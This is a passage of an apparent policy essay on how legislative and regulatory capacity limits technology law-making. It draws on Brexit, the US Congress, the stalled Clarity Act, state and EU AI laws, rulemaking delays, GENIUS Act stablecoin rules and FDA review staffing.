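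Eisensee and Strömberg doubt that the Olympics distracted the officials themselves. They got the same result after dropping the four most political Summer Games from their data. They also dropped the busiest third of each year's news, when a scandal or an attack might have occupied officials, and the effect of a crowded news programme was as large or larger. So the crowding out happened in television schedules, before the decision reached officials, and a bigger relief office wouldn't have prevented it.

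These were small decisions. For most of the period, an ambassador could initially release only $25,000. A 600-page statute is much harder to produce, but officials who neglect small, easy decisions when the news is busy seem unlikely to give difficult ones more care.

But they also found that a disaster was about 7 percent more likely to make the news if the networks had covered the same type of disaster on another continent in the previous three days. If technology news works the same way, a run of AI incidents would, at least for a while, draw attention to the next AI incident and away from, say, a problem with gene therapy.

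### Brexit as a test of a whole government

Brexit put new work on nearly every part of the British government at once, so it resembles simultaneous technological change more closely than the Olympics do. At the peak, 22,000 officials were preparing to leave the European Union, according to the National Audit Office's *The cost of EU Exit preparations*. Departments spent at least £4.4 billion on the preparations between June 2016 and January 2020.

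The government coped mostly by hiring. The civil service grew by about 30,000 posts after mid-2016, much of it to provide capacity for Brexit, according to Civil Service World's *£4.4bn spent on departmental Brexit prep by 31 January, NAO finds*. Senior people were harder to add. Brexit took up 12 percent of senior civil servants, The Independent reported, but only about 5 percent of the service as a whole. The agriculture and environment department, the Home Office and the tax authority carried more than half of the burden on departments.

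Parliament could not make room for Brexit legislation by hiring more staff. In *Legislating Brexit*, the Institute for Government, a London think tank, warned that leaving the EU might take up to 15 new bills on top of the main one. A typical annual programme had about twenty bills, so there would be very little room for anything else.

The squeeze was much milder than that. The Institute for Government's *Government and Parliament relations deteriorating due to Brexit and minority government* reports that Parliament had passed 48 government bills by the end of the long session that began in 2017, comparable with most earlier sessions. The previous record-length session, from 2010 to 2012, had produced 47 in 295 days. The later session lasted over 340 days, so the pace dropped from about 16 bills per hundred days to about 14. The New Statesman reported that, at one point in the session, only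 nine of the 45 bills the government had introduced dealt with Brexit.

Those nine were big, however, and members of Parliament had spent about 155 hours debating Brexit bills, according to the BBC's *Did Parliament do anything that wasn’t Brexit-related this year*. The content of the rest suffered too. Halfway through the session, Lilly noted in *A low-key year in Parliament, but it's not all Brexit's fault* that the bills passed so far weren't the kind a newly elected government would normally bring forward. A new government usually does its most ambitious work in its first session.

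Outside the chamber there are signs of a larger effect. The number of new British laws unrelated to Brexit fell about 17 percent in one year, from 2,233 to 1,861, according to The Global Legal Post's *Brexit unbound*. Totals that high must include minor regulations as well as acts of Parliament. The government also postponed a package of workplace reforms that it had billed as the biggest in over 20 years. But the total number of laws was 4,241 five years earlier, so most of the decline came before that year, and Brexit can't be the whole explanation.

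No one can cleanly separate the effect of Brexit from that of the government's weakness. Theresa May lost her majority in the 2017 election, and a government without a majority avoids controversial bills however much time it has. Lilly blames both. I read the numbers as evidence of modest crowding out, mainly in the ambition of other laws and the time of senior people. Counting only the bills passed would miss most of this effect.

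### Congress by the numbers

Congress numbers its public laws in order, so the last number of each two-year Congress gives the total.

| Congress | Years | Public laws |
|---|---|---|
| 100th | 1987–88 | 713 |
| 103rd | 1993–94 | 465 |
| 104th | 1995–96 | 333 |
| 106th | 1999–2000 | 580 |
| 110th | 2007–08 | 460 |
| 115th | 2017–18 | 442 |
| 117th | 2021–22 | 362 |
| 118th | 2023–24 | 274 |

The 119th Congress sits until January 2027, and it is too early to judge how many laws it will enact because many laws are signed near the end of a Congress. The president signed more than a hundred of the 118th Congress's laws on or after 23 December 2024, less than two weeks before that Congress ended.

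Congress is passing fewer laws, but the decline overstates the loss of output. Congress increasingly packs unrelated measures into a few very large bills, especially the annual defence and spending bills, and each of these counts as one law. Bundling is a sensible way to pass more measures when floor time is short, although most members can't read what they are voting on.

Congress also has fewer people to do the work. In 1995 a new Republican majority cut House committee staff by more than a third and closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on new technologies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had about 5,000 employees in the early 1990s and has had around 3,000 for most of this century.

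The total in the table rose to 580 five years after the staff cuts, so the cuts are unlikely to have reduced the number of laws. Staff probably affect the quality of laws, and how much Congress relies on lobbyists to draft them, more than the number that pass.

A typical Congress introduces well over 10,000 bills and enacts a few percent of them at most, so it is normal for most of the hundreds of AI bills to fail. Still, a few important measures on AI, digital assets and biotechnology became law in 2025. In May, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The stablecoin law followed in July. In December, Congress attached restrictions on federal dealings with certain foreign biotechnology companies to the annual defence bill. None of these laws sets general safety duties for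 developers of frontier AI.

Disagreement explains that gap better than a lack of time does. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. Senators had time for that vote, but they haven't agreed on what national rules should replace the state ones, or whether there should be any.

### How the Clarity Act stalled

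The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act is the best recent case for telling the two explanations apart, because it had the support of a powerful industry and the president, as well as a slot on the Senate floor. The bill would divide oversight of crypto markets between the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stocks and bonds, and the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The House passed it 294 to 134 in July 2025, with 78 Democrats in favour, according to a COIN360 timeline.

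The Senate took fourteen months to hold its first floor vote. In January 2026, one of its committees rejected an ethics amendment to the bill along party lines, Fortune (2026) reported. A second committee approved its version in May. *Clarity Delayed*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes several disputes that then stalled the bill. Banks objected that crypto companies could still offer customers rewards that resembled interest and would draw deposits away. Police and prosecutors worried about money laundering and doubted that the CFTC had enough staff for the job. Democrats and some Republicans wanted to stop politicians from profiting from crypto, since the president had disclosed over $1.4 billion in income from his family's crypto businesses in 2025.

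A July draft of the Clarity Act would have barred the president, the vice president and members of Congress from issuing cryptocurrencies. Critics objected that it didn't cover politicians' children, and the talks failed. The calendar became a problem only after that, as the bill piled up with other Senate business before the summer recess. The majority leader, John Thune, called the schedule a "trainwreck". The Senate left on 8 August without voting, although Thune had already scheduled a procedural vote for the day after it returned (Ostroff and Sommerfield, 2026, *Senate adjourns without Clarity Act vote*).

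On 15 September a Senate motion to advance the Clarity Act failed by 49 votes to 50, with all Democrats and four Republicans against it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The motion needed 60 votes and Republicans held 53 seats, so even a united party would have needed seven Democrats. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) attributes the defeat to entrenched Democratic opposition, and Law360's *Dems Block Crypto Bill Over Ethics Concerns* attributes it to the weakness of the ethics provisions.

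So disagreement killed the motion. Senators had five weeks of recess in which to negotiate, and it didn't produce a single Democratic vote.

A shortage of floor time may have made the Clarity Act's defeat harder to reverse. The Senate's stablecoin bill lost a similar vote, 48 to 49, in May 2025, also because Democrats were worried about the Trump family's crypto interests. American Banker's *Stablecoin bill fails procedural vote as Democrats back out* reported that several of them still wanted a deal. They got one, and the bill was law by July. The Clarity Act lost its vote much later in a Congress. Before the vote, Steptoe counted 14 session days left before the October recess and 22 more before the end of the year. If the bill doesn't pass by January, its supporters must start again in both chambers.

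*Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Senator Cynthia Lummis, one of the bill's main backers, was still arguing in mid-November that it closed a loophole Democrats had complained about. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so they have little reason to hurry.

The sequence suggests a rule of thumb for other bills. If a majority leader schedules a bill and it loses by eleven votes, more floor time wouldn't have saved it. Limited bandwidth is the likelier cause when a bill has the votes but never gets a slot. These failures are much harder to count because they produce no roll call.

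### Making law somewhere else

A national government can avoid a backlog in its legislature by sending work to other lawmakers. American states have passed AI laws without Washington asking them to. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also requires independent audits from 2028.

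Three state legislatures thus finished frontier AI laws while Congress finished none. State legislatures have their own floors, calendars and committees, so a crypto bill in the US Senate takes no time from them. Most also lack the Senate's 60-vote threshold. Democrats controlled both chambers in all three states, which probably helped at least as much as the separate calendars did.

The European Union shows that a single legislature can also handle many issues at once. Between 2022 and 2024 it adopted the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act for online platforms, the Data Act, the AI Act and a regulation on crypto-assets. The crypto-assets regulation covers both stablecoins and crypto trading, which Congress split between the GENIUS Act and the Clarity Act. Different parliamentary committees negotiate with different groups of national officials, often in the same months, and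 the full Parliament mostly votes on finished deals. In Jones and Baumgartner's terms, the EU does in parallel much of what Congress does in sequence. Even so, the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption.

China went further and left its early AI rules to ministries. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, then on deepfakes, then on generative AI. It published a draft of the generative AI rules in April 2023 and issued the final version with six other agencies in July. The rules took effect on 15 August, about four months after the draft, while the OCC took about eight months to turn its stablecoin proposal into a final rule. The final version of the Chinese rules was softer than the draft in several respects, so the comments had some influence.

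### What parallel law-making costs

Lawmakers working in parallel write overlapping laws. A company that has a serious incident with a frontier model may have to report it in California within 15 days and in New York within three days. The company can meet both requirements by following the stricter one, so the laws don't truly conflict. This duplication is mostly an annoyance to the companies these laws cover, which have over $500 million in revenue.

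The burden on the states may be larger. Each state needs someone who can judge a safety framework, and few people can. When three states review the same document, they use three times as much expertise as one state would and learn little more. A joint office could fix this, but the states would have to agree to set it up.

Conflicts between state and federal governments can waste legislators' work. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If Congress passes a national law that overrides the states, much of the states' work will have been wasted. But Congress could instead copy the state rules that have worked, without having to run its own trials.

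In Europe, drafting laws in parallel moved some of the legislative backlog from adoption to revision. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness counted about 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. Committees that work in parallel can each produce a reasonable law without anyone checking how the laws fit together. The EU has since had to amend several of its technology laws and has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

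Ministry rules are weak in a different way because they depend on powers granted by existing law. China's generative AI measures rely largely on existing statutes for their penalties, and the ministries could move fast partly because they claimed few new powers. American agencies face a similar limit, and their rules can also change with the president. The SEC pursued crypto companies aggressively under President Biden and reversed course under President Trump. PYMNTS's *Crypto's DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026) reported that, with the Clarity Act stalled, banks and exchanges turned to the SEC and the CFTC for the answers Congress hadn't given them. Both agencies have said they are willing to write the rules themselves. A future chair can start to undo those rules, which would mean another proposal, another round of comments and probably another lawsuit.

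## Measuring how long agencies take to write rules

The SEC and the CFTC can write crypto rules without waiting for Congress, but doing so takes time. A federal rule goes through a series of steps, and only a few of them have a minimum length.

| Step | Minimum length | What makes it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Research, analysis and drafting | None | Hard technical questions, cost-benefit studies, staff busy with other rules |
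| White House review of the proposal | None; officially 90 days at most, with extensions | Disagreement between departments, other rules in the queue |
| Public comments | Usually 30 to 60 days | Requests for more time |
| Answering comments and revising | None | Many or difficult comments, fear of lawsuits |
| White House review of the final rule | None; same limit as before | Same as before |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | Usually 30 days, or 60 for a major rule | Companies needing time to prepare |
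| Lawsuits | None | Court schedules, appeals |

White House reviewers see only major rules. Their workload has grown because President Trump extended the review to independent agencies such as the SEC in February 2025.

The fixed waits add up to about four months for a major rule. Staff can work on other things in the meantime, so these waits delay the rule but use hardly any capacity. A rule that takes four years spends more than 90 percent of that time in the open-ended steps, where it competes with other rules for the same economists and lawyers.

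Answering comments alone can be a big job. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee 2012), an official recalled that the Fish and Wildlife Service received more than 600,000 comments when it proposed to protect the polar bear. Only a small percentage made a substantive point, but staff had to separate those from the form letters. AI tools should now make that sorting easier.

### The ossification dispute

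Ossification is the process by which tissue turns to bone. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), applied the word to rulemaking at a conference in 1990. Thomas McGarity, a law professor in Texas, set out the full argument in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992).

McGarity mainly blamed the courts for the slowdown. In the early 1970s federal judges began to take what they called a hard look at new rules. They could strike down a rule if the agency failed to explain its reasoning in detail, justify any change from its earlier policy or consider alternatives. Agencies protected themselves by compiling huge records in advance. Presidents and Congress added other demands, such as cost-benefit studies. McGarity concluded that agencies had become slow, that they abandoned some rules and never began others, and that they sometimes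 issued informal policies where they should have written a rule.

Much of the evidence came from a few agencies. The Federal Trade Commission took one or two years to write a rule in the early 1960s, but McGarity thought that an average rule might take five years by the time he wrote. The federal highway safety agency lost six of its twelve court cases over rules and only one over recalls, so it largely gave up writing rules and ordered recalls instead. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took more than seven years on average to write a standard between 1981 and 2010, with times ranging from 15 months to 19 years.

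Yackee and Yackee, of the University of Wisconsin, doubted that such cases were typical. They collected every rule that the Department of the Interior, which manages federal land and wildlife, put out for public comment from 1950 to 1990, more than 2,700 rules. They compared the years up to 1975 with the years after, when ossification had supposedly set in.

The department proposed over 50 percent more rules a year in the later period and finished about 88 percent of them, almost the same share as before, but it took longer. Before 1976 it finished about 80 percent of rules within 200 days of proposing them, and afterwards only 40 percent. It still finished 65 percent within a year and about 90 percent within two. Fewer than one rule in a hundred took five years.

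Some of the extra time went into better explanations. The National Park Service's average final rule grew from 849 words to 4,014. In 1959 the Park Service could change the regulations for two parks in Utah by announcing that it had considered "all relevant matters presented", without saying what they were.

The earlier *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) covered all active rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and reached much the same conclusion.

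OSHA's seven-year figure is so much longer than the time most of Interior's rules take, which is less than a year, mainly because the two figures describe different kinds of rules. Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University and a leading proponent of the ossification theory, conceded in his reply, *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012), that most rules are routine and that agencies finish them quickly. He applies the theory only to controversial rules with high stakes, which he equates roughly with the hundred or so a year that the White House classes as economically significant. If an agency issues 95 routine rules that take nine months each and five major ones that take seven years each, the average is just under 13 months, and 95 percent of the rules are final within a year. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same agency depending on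 whether they study all its rules or only the major ones.

Studies also start counting at different points. Yackee and Yackee counted from the published proposal, as they acknowledge, because nobody records when an agency began to think about a rule. OSHA's seven years include the work before the proposal, which can take longer than the work after it. Wendy Wagner and two colleagues studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution and found that the agency spent about four years on a rule before proposing it and a year and a half afterwards. Pierce applies that ratio to Interior and suggests that most of its rules took six to eight years. This seems much too high, because the EPA had to work out how much of each toxic pollutant a factory could avoid emitting, while many Interior rules covered matters such as fishing in a wildlife refuge.

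Major rules are slow, but it is less clear that court review and other procedures cause the delay. In *Ossification's Demise*, Johnson found that the EPA generally finished rules within 1.5 to 2 years, and that the rules under the strictest procedures took little longer than the rest. He warns that the same pattern could appear if the agency had stopped attempting the most contentious rules. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes an earlier analysis of 150 EPA rules, in which Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took. Rules can also take a long time because officials consider them unimportant, which partly explains why the Food and Drug Administration spent over ten years deciding what share of peanut butter must be peanuts.

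None of these studies can measure rules that agencies never proposed. Yackee and Yackee (2019) matched four decades of statutes to the rules that followed and found that agencies issued binding rules in response to only a minority of the authorisations Congress gave them. Some of the other authorisations may not have needed a rule. Agencies may also choose guidance more often now. In 2010 none of the eleven Interior officials whom Yackee and Yackee interviewed saw informal guidance as a substitute for a rule, mostly because courts deferred to rules, but the Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024.

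### When one agency gets a new stream of work

Interior's records also offer a rare chance to study what happens when an agency's workload rises sharply. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 required the Fish and Wildlife Service to decide which species to protect, one rule at a time. The service had proposed 15 to 20 rules a year in the 1960s. In the 1980s it often proposed more than 50 a year, mostly about species.

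The service kept proposing about 16 other rules a year and finished nearly all of them within a year. But its spending also rose, and in the early 1980s it stopped issuing separate hunting and fishing rules for each refuge every year because doing so had become too costly. The service handled the new work with more money and one fewer task, and it is hard to tell how it would have done without either change.

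The species rules took longer. The service finished a little under 60 percent of them within a year, although many had a one-year statutory deadline. The rules often required difficult scientific evidence, and some were highly contentious politically.

At Interior, rules from the whole department also went through the Solicitor's Office for legal review. Officials called the office a "black hole" because drafts could sit there for months or years. The same lawyers handled the department's lawsuits, which took priority, so a surge in litigation could delay rules across the department.

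### What a deadline does

Congress often responds to slow agencies by writing a deadline into the statute. The R Street Institute's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines* (2015) reports that agencies met under 50 percent of these deadlines, and the think tank counted more than 1,400 misses between 1995 and 2014. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that agencies missed 78 percent of the deadlines on 159 rules due in 2011. These counts treat a rule that is a week late the same as one that is six years late, so they exaggerate the harm somewhat.

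Scott Atherley, who wrote the R Street study, blames missed deadlines on unrealistic dates and the lack of any penalty. Congress also sets many deadlines at once, and an agency can't give every rule priority. Mastrodimos (2023) cites a hazardous-waste statute from 1984 that gave the EPA at least 44 deadlines, and the Dodd-Frank financial reform of 2010 set far more.

If the number of staff stays the same, a deadline changes the order of the work without reducing it. In the earlier example, an office can finish ten files a year and receives nine, so a file spends 12 months there on average. If Congress sets deadlines for some of the nine, and staff always take those next when they finish a file, those files move ahead of the others, but the office still has nine files a year to finish.

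| Files with a deadline | Average time for those files | Average time for the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12 months |
| 3 of 9 | 3 months | 17 months |
| 8 of 9 | 7 months | 55 months |

The average over all nine files is 12 months in every row. If stablecoins had a deadline and another technology didn't, the other technology would pay for it wherever the same people handled both. (Deadlines for drug reviews work better, but there the companies' fees pay for extra reviewers.)

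*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) also found that agencies with a deadline are more likely to issue an interim final rule, which binds people before the agency invites comments. Many courts accept an approaching deadline as a reason to skip procedures. Skipping them saves months, but companies and the public lose the chance to point out mistakes beforehand.

According to *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, a missed deadline makes a lawsuit against the agency more likely to survive its early stages and the agency more likely to lose. Sylvester (2024) explains that some judges automatically order a late agency to act, while others treat the missed deadline as one factor among several. Under the second approach, an agency can argue that it has more urgent work, so a shortage of bandwidth is a partial legal defence.

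Agencies meet almost 80 percent of the deadlines that courts set, a higher rate than for deadlines set by Congress. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* describes a judge who called the EPA's delay "egregious" after it had missed a statutory date by six years, and who then set new dates. The higher rate doesn't prove that agencies had spare capacity all along, because judges often choose a date after hearing what the agency can manage, and agencies postpone other work to comply with a court order. Many late rules never get to court because nobody has suffered the kind of harm that would entitle them to sue.

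### The stablecoin rules, step by step

The GENIUS Act set no penalty for agencies that missed its one-year deadline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | President Trump signs the Act |
| 25 February 2026 | OCC announces its main proposal |
| 1 May 2026 | Comments on the OCC's proposal close |
| 18 June 2026 | Five agencies jointly propose customer-identification rules |
| 18 July 2026 | One-year deadline passes, with about ten proposals and no final rule |
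| 24 September 2026 | Federal Reserve proposes its rules |
| 21 October 2026 | OCC issues its main final rule |
| 30 November 2026 | Comments on the Federal Reserve's proposals close |
| 18 January 2027 | Act takes effect |

The OCC's main rule took 460 days. The agency spent 222 of them preparing the proposal, 65 between announcing it and closing the comments, and 173 answering the comments and finishing the text. The comment step, the only one with a fixed length, took a seventh of the time. To meet the July deadline at the same pace, the OCC would have needed to publish its proposal by late November 2025, four months after Trump signed the law.

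The OCC had a lot to write because the stablecoin rule covers reserves, redemption, custody, licensing and foreign issuers, and amends four existing parts of the banking regulations, according to the OCC's *GENIUS Act Regulations* (2026). The agency was also changing its capital requirements and bank examinations. Comptroller Jonathan Gould told Congress that these changes had freed about $64 billion in capital, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Touts $64 Billion in Freed Capital, GENIUS Act Rule* (2026). This other work may have slowed the stablecoin rule, but it shows that the rule hadn't taken up all of the agency's time.

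By June, some rules were clearly going to be late. The comment period on the joint customer-identification proposal ran until 21 August (Federal Reserve 2026), five weeks after the 18 July deadline. The OCC's separate proposal on money laundering, published later in June, allowed only 30 days for comments, but that period also ended after the deadline. The agencies could have saved time by issuing interim final rules, as one would expect from Gersen and O'Connell's findings, but on these subjects they chose to miss the deadline and hear the comments first.

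The Federal Reserve was the slowest. In July, when other regulators had already published proposals, its chair, Kevin Warsh, told lawmakers that the Fed was "racing" to meet the GENIUS Act deadline (Law360, *Fed 'Racing' To Hit Genius Act Rules Deadline, Warsh Says*). The Fed published its own proposal more than two months after the deadline (Campbell, 2026, *Fed proposes stablecoin rules under GENIUS Act*).

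On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told the House Financial Services Committee that it would be hard to finish its rule by 18 January because the comment period had closed only the day before (CoinLab, *Fed's Bowman*, 2026). That left the Federal Reserve 49 days to finish the rule after comments closed, a step that had taken the OCC 173 days. At the OCC's pace, the Federal Reserve would finish in late May 2027.

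Her reason explains why the rules will probably be late, but not why the Federal Reserve made its proposals seven months after the OCC. Both agencies worked under the same statute, so the difficulty of the subject can't fully explain the gap. The Federal Reserve may have felt less pressure, since the Act puts the main federal licence for nonbank companies under the OCC. It could also borrow from the OCC's draft, which should have made its own work easier. Priorities seem a likelier cause than a lack of staff, though no one at the hearing said so.

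Travis Hill, chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), was more optimistic about his own agency's rules. But he asked Congress to clarify what should happen when a stablecoin issuer fails, because the Act leaves many questions about this open.

The Act takes effect on 18 January whether or not the Federal Reserve has finished its rules, so some issuers will have to follow a law whose details are still missing. A complete licence application is approved automatically if the regulator hasn't decided on it within 120 days. This gives regulators a much stronger incentive to hurry than a deadline without a penalty, but it also means an overloaded regulator could approve a badly run issuer by falling behind.

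### Europe's missing standards

The EU's AI Act also fell behind schedule, but at a different step. The law took effect in August 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses whether people qualify for credit. Their developers must make them accurate, secure and open to human oversight, among other things.

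The law leaves it to technical standards to define how accurate a system must be and how developers should measure accuracy. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to write them. Companies that follow an approved standard are presumed to comply with the law. The bodies were supposed to finish by April 2025 and didn't. Their committees consist largely of experts sent by companies and other organisations, and they work by consensus, so the Commission couldn't simply assign more staff. Some of the questions were also new. There was no agreed method for testing a hiring system for bias, for example, whereas bankers have long experience of reserves and redemption.

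Many national governments also missed the August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. A company could therefore have faced binding duties without a standard to follow or an official to ask.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The duties would start once the standards were ready, or on fixed dates if the standards took too long. Parliament and the Council kept only the fixed dates, which are 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the first duties would have applied. The standards were missing, but lawmakers also had political reasons to postpone, because dozens of European companies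 had publicly asked for a two-year pause the year before.

The American stablecoin rules were late because agencies took more than a year to draft them and answer comments. In Europe, legislators had finished the text, but standards bodies and national governments were late in making it usable. More lawyers could have sped up the American rules if the agencies had assigned them to the work, but they would have done little for the European standards, which needed engineers to agree with one another.

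Congress and the EU also responded differently to delays. Congress kept its start date, so American issuers have less time to prepare. The EU postponed its start date, so people whom an AI system rejects for a job or loan will wait 16 months longer for the law's protection. Parliament and the Council also spent about eight months negotiating the postponement.

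## Measuring staff and expertise

Headcount is easy to measure, but it doesn't show how much an agency's staff know. After NIST replaced its software-flaw analysts, its headcount recovered half a year before its expertise did, because the new analysts were still in training.

*Risk & Regulation*, a magazine from the London School of Economics, separates regulatory capacity by task. Delivery capacity is the ability to organise work, oversight capacity is the ability to monitor companies and enforce rules, and coordination capacity is the ability to bring scattered agencies and outside groups into a decision. Hiring fifty lawyers would give an AI regulator more delivery capacity but would barely improve its ability to judge the quality of a developer's safety tests.

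### How an organisation learns

The best-developed idea about this kind of understanding is absorptive capacity, the ability to find and use new outside knowledge. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal set it out in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) to explain why some companies make better use of other people's inventions.

"Absorptive Capacity" (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argues that an organisation's ability to recognise and use new outside knowledge depends on what it already knows. A chemist can judge a new chemistry paper in an afternoon, while a good lawyer might not manage it in a month. So a company that does its own research makes its own discoveries and also understands everyone else's better. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, because it can no longer tell which developments matter.

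If the same is true of regulators, an agency that freezes hiring for two years loses two years of work and some of its ability to choose the right people when hiring resumes, because staff need expertise to recognise it in candidates.

Cohen and Levinthal also argued that an organisation's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its employees' knowledge. The people who follow outside research must be able to explain it to the people who make decisions. An agency might employ a skilled AI researcher and learn little from her if she rarely talks to the lawyers drafting the rule.

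Butler and Ferlie (2019), in *Developing Absorptive Capacity Theory for Public Service Organizations*, studied two English public agencies to see how well the private-sector model of absorptive capacity applies to government. An important difference for regulators is that a firm wants knowledge its competitors lack, while a regulator has no competitors and gains when anyone in the industry understands the technology better.

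### Gene therapies and self-driving cars

Ann Keller of the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues built on that difference in *Regulatory Capacity* (2026), a paper for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. They compared how American regulators dealt with two new technologies, gene therapy and connected and autonomous vehicles. Gene therapy includes treatments that use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Connected and autonomous vehicles range from cars that exchange data with the road to cars that drive themselves.

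The evidence appears to come from interviews that a Berkeley team described in an earlier dataset, *The capacity challenge* (2023), which covers the same two cases and uses the same concept. The team held 33 interviews, 19 on gene editing and 14 on vehicles, most about an hour long. The interviewees included agency reviewers, company leaders, scientists, consultants and lawyers. The researchers found some of them through public directories and advisory committee rosters, then asked each one to suggest others.

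When agencies had the money, they invested in expertise much as companies do. Many that lacked money or couldn't recruit used outside knowledge instead. Some preferred this even when they had a choice, because building their own staff would have taken too long. In many cases the regulators understood the technology about as well as the companies did.

Keller and colleagues call two of the strategies "convening" and "seeding". In both, the agency spends its own resources to help outsiders take in, translate and use new knowledge. For example, the FDA might gather gene therapists, companies and academics to discuss how long to watch patients for late side effects. The companies would learn what evidence to collect, and the reviewers would later get better applications. Keller and colleagues describe this as treating absorptive capacity as a public good, because the benefits extend beyond the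 agency.

This strategy is attractive for a small regulator, but the agency still needs at least one person on staff who knows whom to invite and can tell when all the invited companies are wrong.

Gene therapy also had a legal advantage. Under amendments Congress passed in 1962, drug companies need the FDA's approval before they can sell a product. Drug companies, including gene-editing companies, file an investigational new drug application before testing a new treatment on people. The science raised hard questions, since a treatment's benefit may fade or harm may appear years later, but one agency, the FDA, was already responsible for asking them. Keller and Taymor (2019), in *Public Sector Technical Capacity*, found that the FDA's experience with earlier gene therapies gave it an adequate foundation for CRISPR.

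No single agency had the equivalent job for vehicles. American law regulates drivers, vehicles and roads separately. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards for vehicles, and a separate federal agency oversees commercial trucks and buses. States license drivers, police enforce traffic law, and federal and state transport departments maintain roads and signs. A self-driving car is both a vehicle and a driver, so responsibility for its software is split between the federal vehicle safety agency, which has never licensed drivers, and state offices with no experience of testing braking systems.

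More engineers at each agency wouldn't have fixed this lack of coordination capacity. The divided authority may also have made it harder to agree on what the problem was. In *Comparing regulatory processes in genome editing and autonomous vehicles*, Mukherjee, Posch and colleagues (2023) used 33 interviews on the same two technologies and found that people in gene editing broadly expected it to reduce harm, while people in the vehicle field disagreed about whether self-driving cars would make roads safer or more dangerous.

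The good news about expertise should be discounted for several reasons. Regulators were partly judging their own competence, and companies benefit from a well-regarded regulator because its approval is worth more. *The capacity challenge* acknowledges that the agencies it covers control access to a market and so often have the support of the industries they regulate. A regulator of frontier AI that can't withhold a licence would have less of that support. Keller and Taymor also call the FDA a "best-case" agency, with unusually strong backing from Congress. The published transcripts date from July 2018 to April 2020, long before the agency lost much of its staff.

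### What happens when staff numbers change

The effect of staff and time is easier to measure when these changed for reasons unrelated to how hard an agency's problems were. Interviews can't show how much difference more staff would have made. Comparing well-staffed agencies with poorly staffed ones doesn't help much, because governments may send extra people to the agencies with the hardest problems.

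In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge drug companies fees and spend the money on reviewing their applications. In return, the FDA accepted targets for how quickly it would decide. According to the FDA's white paper *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, the staff for new drug reviews grew from 1,277 in 1992 to 2,503 in 2004. Median approval time for the most urgent products fell from 13.2 months in 1993 to 6.4 months in 2003.

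Staff numbers and deadlines changed together, so either could have caused the fall in review times. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) partly separated their effects by studying 843 applications from 1977 to 2000, including fifteen years before the fees. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. The amount of money for staff mattered much more than whether it came from taxpayers or companies.

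That rate can't hold over a large range. At 3.3 months per hundred people, the 1,226 extra reviewers would have shortened reviews by about 40 months, which is longer than a typical review originally took. The figure is a better estimate of the effect of adding the first few hundred people to an agency that was badly short of them. The study also isn't a true experiment, and Congress may have increased staff at times when it was pressing for faster approvals in other ways.

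A report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the extra capacity had largely served to shorten reviews and improve related processes. Under the first two fee agreements, the FDA couldn't spend any of the money on monitoring the safety of drugs after approval. Fees therefore sped up the reviews that companies cared about, while safety monitoring, which mattered more to patients, had to compete for the rest of the budget.

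Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that the FDA approved many drugs just before their review deadlines, and that these drugs were more likely than others to have safety problems later. The FDA found mistakes in the data, and the researchers published a correction. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* covers both versions.

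| | Approved near the deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Severe safety problems, original | 14% | 3% |
| Severe safety problems, corrected | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

Severe problems here mean the drug left the market or later got a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest. The link remained after the correction, but the corrected percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings and said the FDA had missed many too, so the exact ratio is not very reliable.

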